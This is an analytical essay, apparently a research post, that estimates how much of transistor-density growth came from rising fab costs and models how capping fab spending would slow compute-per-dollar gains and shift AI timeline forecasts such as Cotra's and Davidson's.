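Rising costs had to produce about a sixth of the density growth to pay for themselves. Chip makers are unlikely to have kept buying more expensive machines for decades if they got less than that, so α is probably above zero. The table counts all processing costs as fab costs because a more complex process usually needs more materials and staff as well as more equipment. If material and staff costs would have risen anyway, α would be higher.

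A reasonable estimate is that holding the price of a leading fab at its 1970 level would have eliminated between one third and two thirds of the growth in transistor density. The upper end comes from applying the formula for research effort to fab prices, which rose about 220-fold after inflation between 1970 and 2010, and assuming that this rise alone sustained progress. That end is probably too high, because designers and chip makers' own researchers also contributed, and density kept growing when fab prices stood still in the late 1990s.

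The lower end is less certain. Density barely improves without new machines, and equipment makers did much of the research behind them. If machine prices had not risen, equipment makers would have had less money for research and less freedom to build complicated tools. It is hard to believe they would have made more than two thirds of the same progress, particularly since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

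By this reasoning, α is between 0.2 and 0.6, with a central estimate of 0.4. The twenty-year doubling time in the LessWrong argument requires an α of 1, which would mean that density could not have grown at all without more expensive fabs, and the late 1990s are strong evidence against that. An α near zero would require equipment makers to have delivered almost the same machines at constant prices for decades, and nothing in the record suggests that they could have.

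The range fits the decades before about 2012 better than recent years. Wafer prices rose so fast between 2020 and 2025 that small changes in the assumptions greatly change the estimate of α. For those years, α would be only about 7% if holding wafer prices level with inflation had halved density growth, but over 50% if it had cut that growth by three quarters. The higher figure seems more plausible for recent nodes, because the industry has no larger wafer to move to and the finest layers now depend on EUV machines.

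## What would a slowdown do to transistor costs and AI forecasts?

If spending on fabs could grow only as fast as world GDP, computing per dollar would probably double about every five years, compared with 3.5 years on Barnett's trend. The doubling time would reach 22 years only if all past progress had come from rising spending on fabs. A slowdown to five years would barely change AI forecasts for the next few years, because AI companies get most of their extra computing by spending more money. But it would delay developments forecast for the 2040s by several years, because spending can't keep growing so fast and cheaper hardware will then have to provide most of the growth in computing.

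### A formula for the slowdown

Let T be the present doubling time of computing per dollar, α the fab-driven share and k the slowdown factor. Each year, computing per dollar completes 1/T of a doubling. Rising fab costs account for α/T of this, and the other (1 − α)/T would happen without them. If fab costs grow k times more slowly, their contribution shrinks to α/(kT) and the rest stays the same. Adding the two gives

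new doubling time = T / [(1 − α) + α/k].

The formula adds the growth rates of the separate contributions, which assumes that better designs bring the same percentage gain each year whether or not fabs improve. In a slowdown, that gain could shrink if designers run out of ideas with few additional transistors to work with, or it could grow if they make better use of each node because it stays in production longer.

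The table starts from Barnett's 3.5 years and shows how much more computing a dollar would buy in 2050 than in 2026. The commenter's k of 6.25 mixes nominal fab costs with real GDP, while a k of 3.5 fits the inflation-adjusted growth of fab costs in recent decades.

| Fab-driven share α | Doubling time, k = 6.25 | Gain by 2050 | Doubling time, k = 3.5 | Gain by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no slowdown) | 3.5 years | 116-fold | 3.5 years | 116-fold |
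| 0.25 | 4.4 years | 43-fold | 4.3 years | 50-fold |
| 0.4 | 5.3 years | 23-fold | 4.9 years | 30-fold |
| 0.5 | 6.0 years | 16-fold | 5.4 years | 21-fold |
| 1 | 22 years | 2-fold | 12 years | 4-fold |

The result depends much more on α than on k. At the central estimate of 0.4 for α, the doubling time would be 5.8 years even if fab costs stopped rising. k makes a large difference only when α is close to 1.

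That estimate of α is for the cost per transistor, and α may be lower for computing per dollar. Only about a third of the gain in 16-bit arithmetic per dollar between Nvidia's A100 and B200 chips came from cheaper transistors. If fabs accounted for 40% of that third and none of the rest, α would be 0.13 and the doubling time would rise only to 3.9 years. But designers can't improve architecture forever without more transistors, so 0.4 seems a better guess over several decades.

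The table also assumes the limit takes effect now. If spending on fabs grew at the pace of Rock's law until 2036, it would reach about 0.6% of world GDP. If the slowdown began only then, with an α of 0.4 and a k of 3.5, the gain by 2050 would be 52-fold instead of 30-fold.

The starting trend is just as important. Computing per dollar for AI hardware has recently doubled about every 2.6 years. The same slowdown would lengthen that to 3.6 years, and computing per dollar would grow 97-fold by 2050. Barnett's trend, which doubles every 3.5 years, gives a similar 116-fold gain with no slowdown, so forecasters who use it have in effect already allowed for a moderate slowdown.

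### What would happen to the cost per transistor?

The same formula applies to transistor costs, which fell by 7–8% a year after inflation between the 5 nm and 2 nm nodes. If they kept falling by 7.5% a year, a transistor in 2050 would cost 15% of today's price. With an α of 0.4 and a k of 3.5, the decline would slow to 5.4% a year, and the transistor would cost 26% of today's price. In the commenter's extreme case, the decline would slow to 1.2% a year, and the transistor would cost 74% of today's price.

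Fabs may drive a larger share of progress at recent nodes than they did in the past. With an α of 0.6, transistor costs would fall by 4.4% a year. The formula isn't useful for large AI chips if their transistors are already becoming more expensive, as Creative Strategies estimates. For those chips, a limit on fab spending might hold costs down for a while, because manufacturers would delay moving to expensive new nodes.

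### Longer-lived fabs

When new nodes arrive less often, a fab stays competitive for longer. Suppose a $30 billion fab makes 600,000 wafers a year. If a newer node makes it uncompetitive after five years, it has made three million wafers, and the fab's cost works out to $10,000 per wafer. If it stays competitive for ten years, that drops to $5,000, plus some extra spending on repairs.

If capital makes up 60% of the cost of a leading-edge wafer, as Jones estimated, halving the capital cost would make the wafer 30% cheaper. At a doubling time of 3.5 years, that equals a little under two years of progress. The real gain would be smaller because owners already keep most old fabs running after writing them off, making chips for cars, appliances and other products that don't need the newest node.

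Using each fab for longer would also let the same budget support more production. The roughly $75 billion that chip makers spend each year on leading-edge processors buys two and a half fabs at about $30 billion each, which together can make 1.5 million wafers a year. Total capacity levels off at 7.5 million wafers a year if each fab stays at the leading edge for five years, and at 15 million if it stays there for ten. AI companies could then buy twice as many chips without annual spending on fabs rising.

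Yields would keep improving too. Suppose 80% of 100-square-millimetre chips work when a node is new and 95% work once it is mature. The cost of a working chip then falls by 16%. For an 800-square-millimetre chip, yield rises from 17% to 66%, and the cost falls by almost three quarters. Makers of large AI chips would therefore benefit most from a mature node, unless they already avoid low yields by splitting their products into chiplets.

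All these gains have a limit. Yield can't exceed 100%, and a fab's capital cost per wafer can't fall below zero. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that in the extreme case where all chip research ends, manufacturers could still remove some inefficiency from existing production, but prices would soon stop falling.

### Less production to learn from

Slower growth would also give chip makers less new experience. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues that found experience curves, in which costs fall as cumulative output grows, in about 60 areas of manufacturing. For memory chips, Irwin and Klenow estimated that costs fall about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output.

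If a fab's annual output is constant, each doubling of its cumulative output takes longer than the last. Cumulative output doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the second, then again by the end of the fourth and eighth years. The first 20% saving therefore takes one year and the third takes four, so a node that lasts twice as long doesn't bring twice as much learning.

The effect on the whole industry could be larger. If all experience carried over from one generation to the next, cutting growth in transistor production from 60% to 30% a year would reduce the yearly saving from about 14% to 8%. Slower price cuts would probably also slow sales growth, leaving less money for research and less experience to learn from.

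The benefits of longer-lived fabs would come mostly in the first decade or so after a slowdown began, while the loss of experience and research would grow over time. The formula may therefore be too pessimistic about the 2030s and too optimistic about the 2040s.

### What do AI forecasters assume about hardware?

Cotra's 2020 report forecast that the price of computing would keep halving every 2.5 years, then level off after a million-fold improvement. Epoch AI's summary of the report lists two other trends that make a transformative model affordable. The computing needed for a given result halves every two to three years as algorithms improve, and spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

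The report gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and a 78% chance that it would be affordable by 2100. Once spending reaches its cap, it can grow only as fast as GDP. Cheaper hardware then accounts for about half of the remaining growth, and better algorithms for nearly all the rest.

The blogger Nostalgebraist reran Cotra's model with less hardware progress. If computing never became cheaper, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 fell from 78% to 34%. If hardware improved roughly 860-fold, the chance was 52%. Doubling every 4.9 years, hardware would pass that 860-fold improvement in the 2070s, so a moderate slowdown would leave the chance by 2100 between 52% and 78%. In the commenter's extreme case, hardware would improve only about tenfold between 2026 and 2100, and the chance would be well below 52%.

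These changes are modest because Cotra was so uncertain about how much computing a transformative model needs. The central estimates in the report run from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 13 orders of magnitude. Slowing the gain by 2050 from 116-fold to 30-fold would reduce it by about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

Tom Davidson replaced the fixed hardware trend with a model of its causes in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson fitted past data on hardware research and found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending had recently been growing by about 5% a year, so hardware should improve by 5 × 5 = 25% a year and double every 2.8 years. (These are continuous growth rates, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate.)

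On these numbers, holding spending to a stable share of GDP would do limited harm. If research spending grew only as fast as the world economy, at 3% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow by 15% a year and double every 4.6 years. The LessWrong argument implies that spending buys much less progress. In its example, fab costs have to rise by 83% for each doubling of FLOP per dollar, so doubling fab costs yields only a little over one doubling of FLOP per dollar.

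The two estimates concern different kinds of spending. Davidson's model includes a delay for building or upgrading fabs, but the five doublings are a return on research spending, and a new process can't be used unless someone can afford a fab to run it. The estimate may also overstate the return on research, because fab spending grew over the same period and may have produced some of the gains.

Davidson expected research to take a rising share of GDP, not a constant one. In the model, businesses and governments "wake up" to the value of AI and raise hardware research spending by about 17% a year, up to 1% of world GDP. Such spending was under $100 billion a year, so it could grow more than tenfold before reaching the cap. If GDP grew by 3% a year, reaching the cap would take over 16 years.

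Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI and the economy affect each other, also makes hardware progress depend on research spending. Leaving aside physical limits, its equation is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ,

where H is the amount of computing a dollar of hardware provides, I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ, φ and λ are constants. A positive φ means that progress gets harder as hardware improves. For H to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, which requires

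growth rate of H = (λ/φ) × growth rate of I.

If research received a fixed share of GDP, hardware would eventually improve at a rate proportional to GDP growth. This is like setting α to 1, with research spending in place of fab costs. The adjustment would take years, because past research keeps its value when budget growth slows. But over many decades, the formula with an α of 0.4 may understate the slowdown.

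*GATE* also includes a ceiling on hardware efficiency, and progress slows gradually as hardware approaches it. If the ceiling is 10,000 times today's level, growth is half as fast once hardware has improved 100-fold, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale. The model also makes rapid expansion more expensive, partly because fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and start up. Buying twice as much new computing in a year costs more than twice as much. These added costs depend on how fast the stock of computing grows, so a rising share of output can go into chips as long as the increase is gradual.

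### Where does the growth in training compute come from?

The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. AI chips' performance per inflation-adjusted dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which is close to the fivefold growth in computing.

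Part of the rise in cost comes from longer training runs, which use each chip for more hours. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training time had grown by 53% a year. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost by 1.53 shows that the value of the chips used for each run grew about 2.3-fold a year.

Better algorithms add to this by getting more out of the same computing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, uses an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year. Forecasters multiply computing by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". The last column of the table shows how much of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, comes from each source.

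| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on more chips | 2.3-fold | 30% |
| Longer training runs | 1.5-fold | 15% |
| More computing per dollar | 1.5-fold | 15% |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 40% |

The estimates cover different periods, so the shares are approximate, but hardware prices clearly contribute much less than spending and algorithms. The figure for computing per dollar may be unusually high now. Epoch AI reports that it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

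Spending on AI computing is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

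This growth in spending can't last long. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, or almost 1% of world GDP. AI companies would therefore face the same limit as fabs, but much sooner. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI warns that an end to this trend could slow the growth of training compute after 2027, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

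Chip supply might slow growth even if the money is available. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major fab upgrade takes about two years. If AI companies raise their budgets faster than fabs can expand, some of the extra money only raises prices, as happened with memory in 2026.

### Which forecasts would a slowdown move?

In the essay *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov worked out what happens when AI companies can no longer raise their budgets. The computing power of the largest training systems had been growing about 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which AI companies probably couldn't afford without a large commercial success.

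If budgets stop growing, computing grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, which Nesov put at 1.4-fold a year. Computing would increase 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050 if hardware progress continues at its usual rate. With an α of 0.4 and a k of 3.5, growth would slow from 1.4-fold to 1.27-fold a year, and the second increase would take until about 2060.

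A simple scenario shows how the timing of a slowdown affects different forecasts. Suppose spending on the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year until the start of 2030 and then 3% a year, matching the world economy's real growth. Suppose also that computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year, unless fab limits slow that growth from 2027. The table shows how long the slowdown would delay the largest run in reaching the size otherwise expected at each date.

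| Slowdown | Delay to the level expected in early 2029 | Early 2040 | Early 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25, k = 3.5 | 1 month | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| α = 0.4, k = 3.5 | 1.5 months | 4.6 years | 6.4 years |
| α = 1, k = 6.25 | 5 months | 44 years | 61 years |

The later delays are much longer because hardware becomes the main source of growth in computing. It supplies about a fifth of that growth before 2030 and more than nine tenths afterward, when spending no longer grows fast enough to make up for lost hardware progress.

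These figures don't include improvements in algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year however slowly computing grew, the slowdown in the middle row would delay the effective compute expected in 2045 by only about 15 months. But researchers need computing to test new algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the growth of computing, the delays would be the same as in the table. The true delay is probably between these two cases.

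*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect the "time horizon" of AI agents. This is the length of the software tasks they can complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, they depend on computing power and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also use computing power. Based on OpenAI's forecasts of its own spending up to 2030, the model projects a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend.

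The four-year delay comes from slower growth in spending on computing. A limit on fabs would have a much smaller effect over the same period, because chip prices currently contribute so little to growth in computing. The forecast's results also depend strongly on the link between computing and algorithms, which is hard to measure while both grow quickly.

In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, a reader preferred to count chips instead of dollars:

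training compute = computing per square millimetre × area of chips made × share used in the run × training time.

The reader expected computing per square millimetre to grow by about 20% a year after the boom and chip production by 30%, which together give 1.56-fold growth a year. Counting chips has an advantage here because fab spending affects two of the four terms, paying for both better processes and more wafers. An AI company can get around a wafer shortage by outbidding phone makers, but only until it and its competitors are using most of the supply.

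Lower profit margins would also help for a while. Nesov estimated that chip makers' profits account for at most 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing those profits entirely would save less than three of the 22 years needed for the next 2,000-fold increase.

Events since 2020 also suggest that hardware prices matter little to near-term forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra predicted spending and FLOP per dollar fairly accurately, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. When John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, its forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten concludes that such AI is on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. If so, a limit on fab spending would come too late to delay it.

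### Could AI loosen the limit?

The limit on fabs depends on how fast the world economy grows, and AI might speed that up. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Cotra defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. At that rate, the economy would double every 2.5 years, and fab costs could keep following Rock's law while falling as a share of GDP.

Less dramatic GDP growth would also help. A k of 3.5 corresponds to real fab costs rising about 10% a year. If real GDP grew by 5% a year, k would fall to about 2, and with an α of 0.4, computing per dollar would double every 4.4 years instead of every 4.9. If real GDP grew by 10% a year, fab spending would not have to slow.

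Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe two loops of this kind. Better AI automates more tasks, which increases its economic impact and attracts more investment in AI. Better AI also speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper and allows better AI.

The loop through research is probably stronger. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy considers a world where AI has automated all cognitive work but there is no additional machinery or equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that GDP would rise about sixfold, while hardware research would go about 100 times faster. Much of the economy needs physical equipment for every extra unit of output, whereas a better chip design can be copied at almost no cost.

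Much smaller research gains would cancel a moderate slowdown. With an α of 0.4 and a k of 3.5, progress that doesn't depend on rising fab costs would need to be about 48% faster to bring the doubling time back to 3.5 years. AI could contribute by improving chip designs, raising yields or finding cheaper ways to make the same transistors. However, chip makers still have to test a new process on real wafers, which take months to produce, and AI can reduce the number of failed attempts more easily than the time each one takes.

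Forecasters who want to know when AI will transform the economy can't assume that the resulting growth will pay for the fabs needed to build that AI, because the growth would come only after the AI exists. In 2026 the world economy is growing by about 3%, with no sign yet of the acceleration that Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires.

Davidson's model partly addresses this, because weaker AI can help build stronger AI. Davidson estimates that if AI could do 20% of the work in the economy, GDP would be 1.2 to 2 times as large. Help from such systems makes the model's forecast about six years earlier than Cotra's. Investors who expect AI to be profitable can also pay for fabs before growth arrives. They are already doing this, which has raised the share of world GDP spent on chips without any jump in GDP growth.

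But this reply is weakest when the slowdown matters most. If AI transforms the economy by the early 2030s, a limit on fabs will have delayed it by months at most. A long delay is possible only if AI has not transformed the economy by then, in which case it has probably done little to raise GDP growth. A forecast for the 2040s should therefore not assume that rapid AI-driven growth will pay for the fabs, though it can reasonably include some help from AI in chip research.

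Even a sudden rise in growth would take time to increase the chip supply. TSMC says a new process takes five to seven years to go from the start of development to high-volume production. If AI began to speed up the economy in 2035, the extra money could pay for more fabs that use existing processes within two or three years. A new process funded by that money might not reach customers until after 2040, unless AI also shortened development.
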